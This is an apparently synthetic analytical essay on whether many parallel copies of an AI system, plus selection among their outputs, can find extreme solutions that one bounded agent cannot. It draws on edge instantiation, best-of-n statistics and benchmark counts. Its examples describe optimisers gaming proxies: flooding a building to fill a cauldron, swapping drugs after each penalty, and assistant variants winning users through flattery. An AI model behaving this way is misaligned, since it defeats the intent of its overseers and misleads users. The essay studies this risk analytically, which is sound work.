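# Whether many copies of an AI system, and selection among them, search further than any one agent can

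## What is the bounded-search objection, and what does it count as the searcher?

The bounded-search objection is a reply to one of the older worries in AI safety, that a capable system will achieve its goal in some extreme way nobody wanted. According to the objection, extreme solutions are hard to find, and a real system has limited computing power and time, so it will stop at an ordinary solution long before it reaches a bizarre one.

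The objection may well be right for one system working on one task. But few systems work like that. Many copies of a model run at once, people who dislike an answer ask for another, and companies keep the versions that do well and drop the others. So it matters whether a limit on each agent (an AI system that acts towards a goal) also limits what they all find together.

### Options, proxies and selectors

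Every task has an option space, which is the set of all answers, plans or policies that someone could try on it. For a traveller going from Leeds to Lima, it contains every chain of flights on sale that ends in Lima. Her objective is what she wants, such as a bearable journey at a fair price. Booking sites can't sort by that, so she sorts by fare. The fare is then a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. An optimiser is anything that searches an option space for options that score well, and a selector is whatever chooses among the candidates. On the booking site, the sorting program and the traveller together act as the selector. Elsewhere the selector may be a proof checker, a product team or a market.

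Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the literal wording of a goal without achieving the intended outcome. They give the example of a student who does well on homework by copying it. The marks are a proxy for the real objective, which is learning the material.

### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

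If a flight search ranks results only by fare, the top flight to Lima may have four stops and two nights in airports. The search is working correctly, but its score ignores stops and travel time, and the cheapest tickets may well be very bad on both. Edge instantiation is this tendency of a strong optimiser to satisfy a stated goal through an extreme case that the people who set the goal did not want. In *Edge instantiation*, a 2016 entry on the reference site Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell the general rule that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

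Yudkowsky's own example starts from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky answered that making each smile as small as possible gives the most smiles, so the best-scoring plan fills space with molecular smiley faces. A maximiser systematically picks such extreme cases. Vagueness in the word "smile" does not explain this, because a random draw from everything that passes for a smile would only sometimes be so strange.

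Yudkowsky doubts the obvious remedy of telling the optimiser to try less hard. In one example, an AI must fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. Its designers score a full cauldron 1 and anything else 0, so extra water earns nothing. The AI may still flood the building, because many helper machines that keep pouring raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The designers then have it accept any plan that is at least 99.9 per cent likely to work. Flooding the building also passes that test, and the AI could still choose it if any stage of its reasoning ranks plans by something else (Yudkowsky suggests disk space).

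Forbidding the bad plan by name causes a different problem. Suppose a town taxes plastic bags below a certain thickness, and the shops switch to bags just thick enough to avoid the tax. The thicker bag is the nearest unblocked strategy, the closest substitute an optimiser finds after someone forbids an unwanted strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI with the goal of human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise all the scheduled drugs, and it starts inventing a new drug that isn't on any list. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and after that to run an advertising campaign. Such substitutes are to be expected, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, because a plan that the programmers had to forbid probably scored well, and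 plans that closely resemble it will often score nearly as well.

The pattern requires a rich domain. Noughts and crosses is too simple, because one can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square does the same job. People must also lack an exact test for what they want, like the one checkmate provides in chess. Under the condition that Arbital's entry lists first, the searcher may be an AI reasoning about consequences, or "some other search" that, when blocked in one place, finds a neighbouring option that fits the same criterion. This wording allows for searchers that are not single agents.

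Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented below the entry that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises one thing minus ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed from the start. He may be right about a single machine. But a company follows much the same process when it releases a product, waits for complaints, forbids whatever caused them and keeps pursuing the same sales figures, regardless of how the product works internally.

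### The objection in four lines

Laid out as an argument, the bounded-search objection runs:

1. Extreme solutions are rare in the option space.
2. Finding a rare solution takes a great deal of search.
3. Each agent can do only a limited amount of search.
4. So AI systems, once people put them to use, will settle for ordinary solutions.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this objection. He says edge instantiation is much less severe in less advanced agents, and he expects that a goal that produced only normal-looking solutions under a narrow search may produce extreme ones when the search widens.

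Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because a rare option can be easy to find. The four-stop itinerary may be one among many thousands, but the sorting program still puts it at the top in a second because checking a fare takes almost no work. The premise holds when each option takes a lot of work to check, or when the scores seen so far don't help predict where to look next.

Premise 3 has better support. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in the discussion under his essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that going through all possible plans is a bad model of how people think and of how realistic AI agents will think. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> plans of twenty steps. Turner says that he usually considers "at most three plans" and relies mostly on habit and a sense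 of what is worth thinking about. He also claims that, even without computing limits, an agent able to reflect on its own thinking would want to avoid plans that merely fool its judgement.

The step from premise 3 to line 4 needs an unstated premise, that a deployment produces nothing beyond what one of its agents could find alone. Premise 3 is about one agent, but line 4 is about everything a deployment produces, which may involve a million runs and many people selecting among the results. The missing premise can't be taken for granted, just as a lottery can have a winner most weeks even though each ticket holder is almost certain to lose.

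Wei Dai, replying to Turner in the same discussion, used human beings to make the point. Each person searches very little, but people still fall into cults and crazy ideologies. He argued that dangerous thoughts are common enough for even this limited search to find them often "on a societal level". He then asked whether an AI as competent as a human society would also have to search as much as the society does. His evidence is thin (he referred Turner to a book on popular delusions that he said he had not read). People also copy one another's follies, so the thousand members of a cult did not each discover its ideas separately.

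Turner partly conceded the point about how common dangerous thoughts are, but held that this did not affect his main argument, which concerned agents built to maximise a grader's verdict. He also observed that in most such cases other people are optimising ideas to win over victims. That observation does not help the bounded-search objection, because if a swindler does the searching, the limit on the victim's own search does not determine the outcome.

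In a dialogue in the post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker called John thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people are wrong to locate it in the AI that decides. He reasons that a hard task needs a powerful plan, and that it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the lethal ones. If John is right, it makes little difference whether one large agent found the plan or a selector picked it from the work of a million small ones.

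A defender of the objection can repair it by changing premise 3 to cover joint search, which is the search many runs do together once something chooses among their results. Joint search has limits too. A million copies that each check a million plans cover one in a hundred million of those twenty-step plans. After this change, though, the defender has to say how far joint search reaches, and the per-agent bound, the limit on the resources one run of one agent can use, no longer determines that.

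### Three ways past the limit of one agent

Many copies of an AI system can run at once. For example, a programmer can ask a coding model for five hundred versions of a function and run each against a set of tests. The versions differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The tests are the selector, and the choice takes effect when the programmer puts the winner into the product. The search needs variation, selection and a choice that takes effect. If the versions were identical, testing all five hundred would find no more than testing one. If nobody tested them, the good or bad version would remain unidentified among the rest, and if nobody acted on the test results, the product would stay the same.

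Attempts can also happen one after another. Someone who keeps rejecting drafts and asking for new ones until she likes one is searching, and she is the selector, even if each run starts with no memory of the last. The story about heroin works the same way. In each round the programmers reject the plans that alarm them, so the plan that goes ahead is one that did not alarm them, either because it is harmless or because they missed the harm.

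The remaining route is choice among variants, which are versions of a system that differ in weights (the numbers a model learns in training), instructions or surrounding software. Developers compare variants in tests, users switch to the assistant they prefer, and companies withdraw products that lose money. The selector picks a way of answering rather than a single answer, and the choice has large-scale effects because the winning variant then handles everyone's requests. No run of that variant has to search for anything extreme. If flattery keeps users, a variant that flatters can win even if none of its runs ever evaluated flattery as a plan.

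This also weakens the hope that modest agents will give modest results. Yudkowsky's point about the cauldron was that one maximising stage is enough to prevent modest results. He meant stages inside an agent, but the stage can also be outside it. Suppose every booking agent stops at the first flight under £700, and a program then collects a thousand of their answers and buys the cheapest. The traveller may still end up on the airport bench if one of the agents happened to find that ticket.

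Some harm can happen without any selection among runs. When each run acts directly on the world, such as by deleting files or sending money, one bad run in a million does its damage immediately, and more runs mean more damage. Such accidents increase with use, but they don't tend towards whatever scores high, and that tendency is what makes search worrying.

### How a market can select without a plan

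Calling a market a searcher can sound like a metaphor, because nobody in it plans which AI assistants it will end up with. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* helps by distinguishing between selection and control, though it presents them as two clusters of examples and doesn't formally define them.

Selection means trying options and comparing them. Demski's standard case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly builds a candidate and gets a score for it, then outputs a single choice after many rounds. Poor candidates along the way only use up computing time. Control means steering along one path. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight, during which it corrects its course from sensor readings, and every turn affects what it can still reach.

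Selection and control often occur together. A chess program can't take back its moves, which makes playing a form of control, but it finds each move by comparing many, which is selection. A selection process can also produce a controller, as evolution produced animals. Demski quotes a definition from the literature on mesa-optimisers (learned systems that themselves optimise) that counts something as an optimiser only if it searches internally, guided by a goal it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in because its designers optimised it to, but it does no searching itself, so it isn't an optimiser under this definition.

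Each firm in a market mostly steers, watching its figures and adjusting the product it sells. Customers make the comparison by buying some products and not others. Several options, a comparison and consequences for the losers are enough for selection, even if nobody has the result in mind. Turner accepted something similar for ideas when he remarked that the major religions are presumably "memetically optimized", shaped by which beliefs spread, with no deliberate choice required. In Demski's account, a filter that accepts or rejects options once is a weak optimiser, and natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats over many rounds. Markets also repeat their selection, although how hard competition presses on AI products is a separate matter.

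Markets, like natural selection, fit Demski's list of features imperfectly. One commenter on his post argued that natural selection lacks three of the four: it can only modify what already exists, earlier results change how good later ones are, and there is no final output that the earlier ones were trials for. Demski had conceded in the post that evolution looks more like a process in which every step counts. Markets have the same limitations. A firm depends for its income on the product it is experimenting with, and an assistant that everyone is used to changes what the next one must be like. Markets therefore select slowly and seldom move far from what is already on sale.

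At the largest scale there may be no selection. *Control vs Selection*, a short post whose author is not confident of the idea, suggests that civilisation changes mostly by control. Nobody can try several societies and keep one, the way one can draw several blueprints for a house and build the best. If that is right, selectors choose among answers, products and firms, each using its own proxy, and none of them compares the effects on society as a whole. By Russell's rule, those effects can then go to an extreme wherever that improves a score.

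## How much do many copies add to one agent's search?

A defender who extends the bounded-search objection to joint search has to say how far many copies get together. The simplest case has independent copies and a selector that recognises every right answer. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt finds the solution. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

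1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose one attempt in a million works. An agent that can afford a thousand attempts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of success. A thousand such agents make a million attempts between them and have a 63 per cent chance, and three thousand have 95 per cent. On average the first success takes 1/*p* attempts, which is a million here, and it makes no difference whether one agent makes them all or a million agents make one each. (Copies that tend to make the same mistakes do worse than this, because their attempts aren't independent.)

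The value of *p* also varies from problem to problem, and an average can hide this. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of *n* attempts is right. If half the problems on a test have a 10 per cent chance of being solved per attempt and the other half have a one-in-a-million chance, a single attempt solves 5 per cent of the test on average. A hundred attempts would solve 99 per cent of the problems if each had that 5 per cent chance, but they solve only 50 per cent of this mixture. Coverage then barely rises until the attempts number in the hundreds of thousands.

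Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach full coverage. This has little practical use, since a budget runs out long before most texts appear. To estimate coverage for *k* attempts, they draw a larger number *N* of samples, count the right answers, and calculate how often a random *k* of the *N* would include at least one. If 2 samples out of 100 are right, ten attempts have a 19 per cent chance of including a right answer.

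### Selection bits

These counts grow so fast that it helps to take logarithms. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure, in bits, of how small a target an optimiser has hit. The target is the share of all possible outcomes that the optimiser ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. Each bit halves that share, so an optimiser that hits a target of one in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) has exerted 10 bits.

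Selection bits apply the same scale to the number of candidates. Choosing one of a thousand is about 10 bits, one of a million about 20, and one of a billion about 30. Doubling the number of copies adds one bit, whether from one to two or from half a billion to a billion.

On this scale, each bit of selection can at most double the chance of any given outcome, whatever the selector. A selector can only choose an outcome that some copy produces, and *n* copies are at most *n* times as likely as one copy to produce it. If a single draft has a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing some bizarre plan, choosing among a billion drafts leaves that chance at no more than one in a thousand. This supports the bounded-search objection. Yudkowsky remarks that random reorderings of the letters in a book would need far more than a trillion tries to match a Shakespeare play. But if the chance per draft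 is one in a million, the limit gives no reassurance about a billion drafts, because a billion times one in a million is more than one.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure leaves out the number of trials and how many of them must happen in series. The objection is fair if the measure is supposed to show how much work an optimiser did, because Yudkowsky's bits describe the result, and two searches can reach the same result with very different amounts of work. With independent draws and a single round of selection, though, the measure roughly tracks the number of trials, since the best of 1,024 candidates typically falls near the top 1/1,024 of what the model produces.

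### How far selection moves the answers

Selection changes how likely each answer is to come out, without changing the model. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability, averaged over the answers that selection delivers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

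For best-of-*n*, where the selector keeps the highest-scoring of *n* independent draws, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the model's original distribution is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper bound, though several papers had treated it as exact. For 1,024 draws it gives 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. That is a little below the 10 selection bits because the winner doesn't always come from the top 1/1,024 of the model's answers.

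The bound is nearly exact when the model rarely gives the same answer twice. If no single answer has a probability above δ, and no two answers have the same score, the bound is off by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With a thousand draws and no answer likelier than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Answers a page long will usually meet that limit on probability, but yes or no answers can't.

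Beirami and colleagues show that the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a selector prefers 1. Ten draws include at least one 1 with probability 1,023/1,024, so further draws change almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or one bit, while the formula grows without limit as draws are added. A million copies nominally provide about 20 bits of selection, but choosing between these two outputs can use at most one.

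The best of *n* draws beats one fresh draw from the same model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. For a thousand draws, that limit is 99.9 per cent. Drawing more can hardly raise the win rate, so any further gain has to come from winning by a larger margin.

### The best of a thousand, a million and a billion

How much better the winner is depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts the expected best of a thousand draws at 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million at 4.9. For a billion it is about 6.1. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a computed value of 6.45 for ten billion and a simple upper bound of √(2 ln *n*) for *n* draws, which shows the diminishing returns.

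If men's heights were exactly normal, with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of a thousand men would be expected to be about 198 cm, the tallest of a million 209 cm, and the tallest of a billion 218 cm, so the last 999 million men would add about 9 cm. A better model can easily help more than additional copies. If its average score is one standard deviation higher, the best of a thousand draws from it should be about as good as the best of fifty thousand from the weaker model.

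In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare, but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. For example, if scores start at 1 and exceed any higher value *x* with probability 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>, the average score is 2. The expected best of *n* scores is about 1.77 times the square root of *n*, so drawing a thousand times as many makes the expected best score about 32 times as high.

| Draws | Selection bits | Upper bound on divergence, in nats | Best normal score, in standard deviations above average | Best heavy-tailed score, where the average is 2 |
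|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 10 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 56 |
| A million | 20 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 1,800 |
| A billion | 30 | 19.7 | 6.1 | 56,000 |

A developer has more reason to keep adding copies if the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare results score far above the rest. Marks out of a hundred can't have a heavy tail, because they stop at a hundred, but the profit from a trading scheme or the audience of a video may well have one. A developer who has seen only a few hundred outputs may have little idea which case applies, or what the best of a million would score, because a small sample mostly lacks the rare results that make up the tail.

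### When each run is too short

So far *p* has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on how much a single run can do, so the per-agent bound still matters. If no run is long enough to reach the solution, *p* is zero, and so is the chance of success with any number of copies.

*Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) calculates how much time running many copies saves. A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices and returns only correct answers, but takes an unpredictable amount of time. One can run *n* copies and stop when the first finishes. If a run's chance of finishing in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has been running, *n* copies are on average *n* times as fast as one. Often, though, every run needs some minimum time, which extra copies can't shorten.

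In their illustration, a run takes at least 100 steps, plus another 1,000 on average. One copy therefore takes 1,100 steps on average, ten copies take 200 and a hundred copies take 110. Adding copies can't bring the time below 100 steps, so the speed-up can never exceed elevenfold. If each copy has to stop after 99 steps, none will find anything, however many there are. When Truchet and colleagues compared their predictions with real runs on three combinatorial problems, the predictions matched well up to about 100 processor cores but were off by about 20 per cent at 256. More than a decade later, *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) noted that the proof of a fully proportional speed-up covers only run times that are memoryless and have no such minimum.

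### A lock with twenty dials

A safe described in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates when copies can make up for short runs. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and opening it by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred. Simon used the clicks to stand for the signs of progress that people follow when they solve problems.

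A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, as many as Simon's safe. Opening it scores about 66 bits on Yudkowsky's scale, whatever the method.

Suppose first that the dials make no sound. A wrong combination reveals nothing except that it is wrong, so only the total number of tries matters. Random guessing takes 10<sup>20</sup> tries on average, and a systematic search that never repeats itself takes half as many. One machine that tests a million combinations a second would take more than three million years to try them all. A million such machines that divide the combinations among themselves would take about three years. A limit on each agent matters only through its effect on the total number of tries. If each of a million copies could make only fifty tries, they would make fifty million in total and have about a one in two trillion chance of finding the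 combination.

Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. An agent working from left to right tries at most ten digits on each of the twenty dials, so it needs at most 200 tries. In the slowest case, the combination is twenty nines and the agent counts up from 0 on every dial. If a million identical copies get 50 tries each and share nothing, every copy sets the same first five dials and stops. Together they have 50 million tries, 250,000 times what one agent would need, but the lock stays shut because no copy has enough tries to finish on its own.

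Luck can weaken this result. If each copy tries the digits in its own random order, a dial takes 5.5 tries on average, and a typical copy gets through about nine dials in 50 tries. About one copy in 2.3 million opens the whole lock, so a million copies have a 36 per cent chance. Many short searches can therefore replace one long one, but they take more than a hundred million tries in total, while a single agent with no limit needs 110 on average. The number of copies needed rises steeply as the runs get shorter, to an average of about 730 million with 40 tries each and about 3.3 trillion with 30. With 19 tries no number of copies is enough, because each of the twenty dials takes at least one try.

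Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove much the same about programs that write text one symbol at a time. Their counterpart to the click is a process verifier, which checks whether an unfinished text can still become a correct one. Suppose the only correct answer is a string of twenty zeros and the program picks 0 or 1 at random. If the verifier checks only finished strings, the program needs about 21 million calls on average to the model that supplies the symbols. If it checks after every symbol, the program needs 40. With a perfect process verifier, the number of possible symbols times the length of the text is always enough calls, which for the lock is 10 × 20 = 200.

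Some tasks can't offer feedback on partial progress, as a safe does when each dial clicks at its correct setting. Botta and colleagues also construct a task in which the model hides a string of digits, and no query reveals anything about the string until one matches it exactly. Every method then needs exponentially many queries, however it divides them. Real process verifiers also make mistakes, and are probably less accurate on unusual beginnings. Simon warned that the safe may exaggerate the savings as a model of evolution, because it assumes that all arrangements are equally probable.

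### Width and depth in language models

A language model can similarly use one long chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before its answer) or many short ones. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using a puzzle about networks. The model receives a shuffled list of links and has to identify which of two points connects to a given starting point.

In the simplest version, the network is two separate chains of *L* links. The analysis assumes that each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. An agent that can make *L* − 1 look-ups can always answer correctly by walking along the chain. With no more than (*L* − 2)/2 look-ups, it is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. In another version, each network has a series of forks, each with a short route and a long one. An agent whose budget is smaller than the forks typically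 require must be lucky at fork after fork. The number of short runs needed for a majority vote to be right two times in three therefore grows exponentially with the number of forks.

These results rest on a simplified picture of how a language model reasons, and Mirtaheri and colleagues call their justification for it heuristic. But their experiments are consistent with it. They trained a small model on the fork puzzle and used a checker to choose among its attempts. They also took majority votes among the answers of a larger reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In both experiments, there was a range of lengths in which making the chains of thought slightly shorter required a large increase in their number to compensate.

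Results from other 2025 tests of models conflict on how common such tasks are. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave a Gemma 3 model long step-by-step tasks. At each turn, the model either reasoned before answering or answered many times without reasoning, using about the same total number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Majority voting over the short answers helped only marginally, far less than reasoning did. However, voting is a weak way to select answers because it discards a right answer that only a few runs reach. The paper also notes that parallel samples have been highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions.

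*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that refining one answer step by step beat parallel sampling with the same amount of compute across several open models, though it describes earlier evidence as mixed. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that selecting the best of many short parallel answers could beat a single attempt with full reasoning and take much less time. Presumably a model can often answer those questions in a short run, so *p* is well above zero and parallel sampling is enough.

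For some problems, no number of copies working in parallel is enough. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) collects examples in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as simulating certain cellular automata (grids of cells that update one generation at a time). Under Amdahl's law, which the paper cites, the part of a job that must be done in order limits the speedup from adding processors. If that part is a tenth of the work, no number of processors can make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

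### Copies that hand on their dials

A serial task still doesn't require a single long-lived agent. If each copy gets 50 tries in the example of the twenty nines, the first copy sets five dials and writes down the digits. The second starts from the note and sets the next five, and so on until the fourth opens the lock. The limit is now the chain's total of 4 × 50 = 200 tries. The other 999,996 copies add nothing, and the chain takes at least as long as one agent with 200 tries would.

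Copies can sometimes save that time too. Each dial in Simon's safe clicks at its correct setting, whatever the other dials are set to, so twenty copies working on a lock like that could take one dial each and combine their digits after ten tries. If a dial clicks only once all the dials to its left are right, the copies have to solve the dials in order.

The chain depends on an accurate note, because a false click recorded for the third dial would send every later copy looking in the wrong place. How well language models build on one another's results has to be tested by experiment. The note can also record failed tries. A copy with only five tries can't finish a dial of this lock, but it can write that 0 to 4 are wrong and leave the rest to the next copy. Forty such copies open the lock. A cap on the length of each run therefore keeps the lock shut only if no information passes from one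 run to the next.

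## What have repeated attempts solved that one attempt did not?

Nobody knows beforehand how likely one attempt is to succeed on a bug in a program or an open conjecture, whereas the chance of opening a combination lock can be calculated from its number of dials. To learn what many copies would find, researchers have to run many and count the successes. They have done this for problems ranging from school mathematics to conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

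### Ten thousand tries at a maths problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues made one of the early large counts of problems solved by repeated attempts, using models that are now long out of date. They took 128 problems from each of two sets of maths word problems, 130 statements to prove in Lean (a programming language in which a computer can check a proof), and a set of programming-contest questions. Two Llama 3 models wrote 10,000 answers to each problem. Every attempt began from the same instructions and had no access to the others. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, a DeepSeek model tried to fix real bugs in open-source software. Each attempt was a long series of edits, and the experimenters stopped at 250 attempts per bug.

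Coverage rose on all five sets. On the software bugs it rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 per cent in a single attempt. Some of the weakest models gained most. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, solved 0.27 per cent of the problems in the MATH set with one sample and 57 per cent with 10,000. But no model in the Pythia family solved any of the programming-contest questions, even with 10,000 samples for each, so *p* was zero for practical purposes. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

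Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6 per cent against 26.7 per cent) and cost less in total ($10.80 against $51).

To predict coverage from the number of samples *n*, Brown and colleagues fitted an exponentiated power law:

coverage ≈ exp(*a* *n*<sup>*b*</sup>)

They chose *a* and *b* separately for each model and task, and both are negative when coverage rises towards 100 per cent. With *a* = −2.3 and *b* = −0.3, coverage is 10 per cent with one sample, 32 per cent with ten, 56 per cent with a hundred, 75 per cent with a thousand and 86 per cent with ten thousand. The first few tenfold increases add roughly the same number of points, and later ones add less. The curve fitted most of the data well but was visibly off for one of the models on the Lean proofs. Because the formula approaches 100 per cent whatever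 the problems are like, a good fit up to 10,000 samples is no evidence that more samples will eventually solve the hardest problems.

Finding a right answer is only useful if someone can pick it out. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.44 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem without the answer key, by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), or by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent correct. The methods missed almost all the newly found right answers because these were too rare to win a vote and the reward model seldom picked them.

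Those rare right answers seem mostly to have come from sound reasoning rather than luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to problems from the easier word-problem set and found the reasoning sound in more than 90 per cent of them, so a better selector could have used the reasoning to help pick out correct answers. Given 10,000 attempts at each problem in that set, the larger Llama model failed to match the answer key on only one, and there the key was wrong.

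### A ceiling that was partly in the answer key

If coverage always followed the power law, enough copies would solve every problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested this on much harder problems in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). FrontierMath consists of mostly unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The answers are usually large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so guesses are rarely correct.

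Epoch ran GPT-5 through the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers 32 times. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web.

| Runs | Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | Problems ChatGPT Agent solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 80 |
| 2 | 101 | 99 |
| 4 | 114 | 117 |
| 8 | 123 | 130 |
| 16 | 130 | 142 |
| 32 | 134 | – |

Each doubling of GPT-5's runs solved fewer new problems than the last: 16, then 13, 9, 7 and 4. Epoch therefore guessed that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50 per cent of the problems, however many times it was run. To check this, Epoch gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each of ten problems, drawn at random from those that no run of any model had solved, and GPT-5 failed every time.

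That check rules out less than it seems to. Epoch gives the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each with an even chance of going right. A single attempt succeeds about once in a thousand, and it takes 709 attempts to have an even chance of success. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance that the thousand extra attempts solved none of them. The experiment shows that a hundred more attempts per problem would not have solved many more problems, but it is weak evidence about what a hundred thousand would do.

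The 127 runs Epoch had on file, from several developers' models, together solved 165 of the 290 problems (57 per cent) at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs contributed 14 such problems, which Epoch attributed to web search, so a new tool added more than another set of similar runs. Epoch extrapolated the two curves, added a generous allowance for the remaining models, and arrived at a ceiling of 70 per cent, which it called guesswork.

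Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on these tiers, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The model was new, and Epoch had also just revised the test to address errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) shows that the revision corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and removed 5, whereas the 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10 per cent.

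No number of copies can get credit for a problem whose answer key is wrong. If all those errors had put the credited answer out of reach, a perfect solver would have stopped at about 57 per cent, the same share that the 127 runs reached. The match is probably a coincidence, since a flawed problem can still lead to the expected answer. According to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the full set, which would put the limit nearer 67 per cent. On either figure, errors in the test probably account for part of the ceiling. Epoch also found that scores were higher across the board on the corrected version.

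The forecast concerned the models of October 2025, so a later model's 87 per cent doesn't refute it. Progress on Tier 4, the hardest tier, suggests that a better model helps more than a second run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro in 2025 that solved six of 48 problems each and eight between them, so the second run added two. Less than a year later, OpenAI claimed 98 per cent for *GPT-6 Astra* on the revised Tier 4. Even allowing for the corrections, the new generation of models added nearly all the remaining problems.

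### Sixty-eight open conjectures

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026, so there is no answer key that could be wrong. Most come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for the number of questions he posed. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. He chose only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

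A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and a checker designed to resist cheating accepts or rejects the result. One valid proof among a thousand failures is therefore enough, which was not true of one correct answer on MATH. However, a model may find the right argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean.

In the benchmark proper, each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. It may also delegate work to subagents, so even one attempt can involve a small search by several agents.

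A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. The other four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable 5, resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent, and by the end it had resolved five. They stress that these extra attempts were unsystematic and don't count as a benchmark score. The table below covers all of Astra's completed attempts on the conjectures it resolved and on those it tried more than once without success.

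| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 | 27 h, 84 h |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 | 5 h, 6 h, 8 h, 12 h, 15 h, 19 h |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 | 8 h, 9 h, 16 h, 17 h |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 h |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 h |
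| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – | – |

Erdős made Conjecture #1 in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections add up to the same total. He believed that the largest of *n* such numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction, however small.

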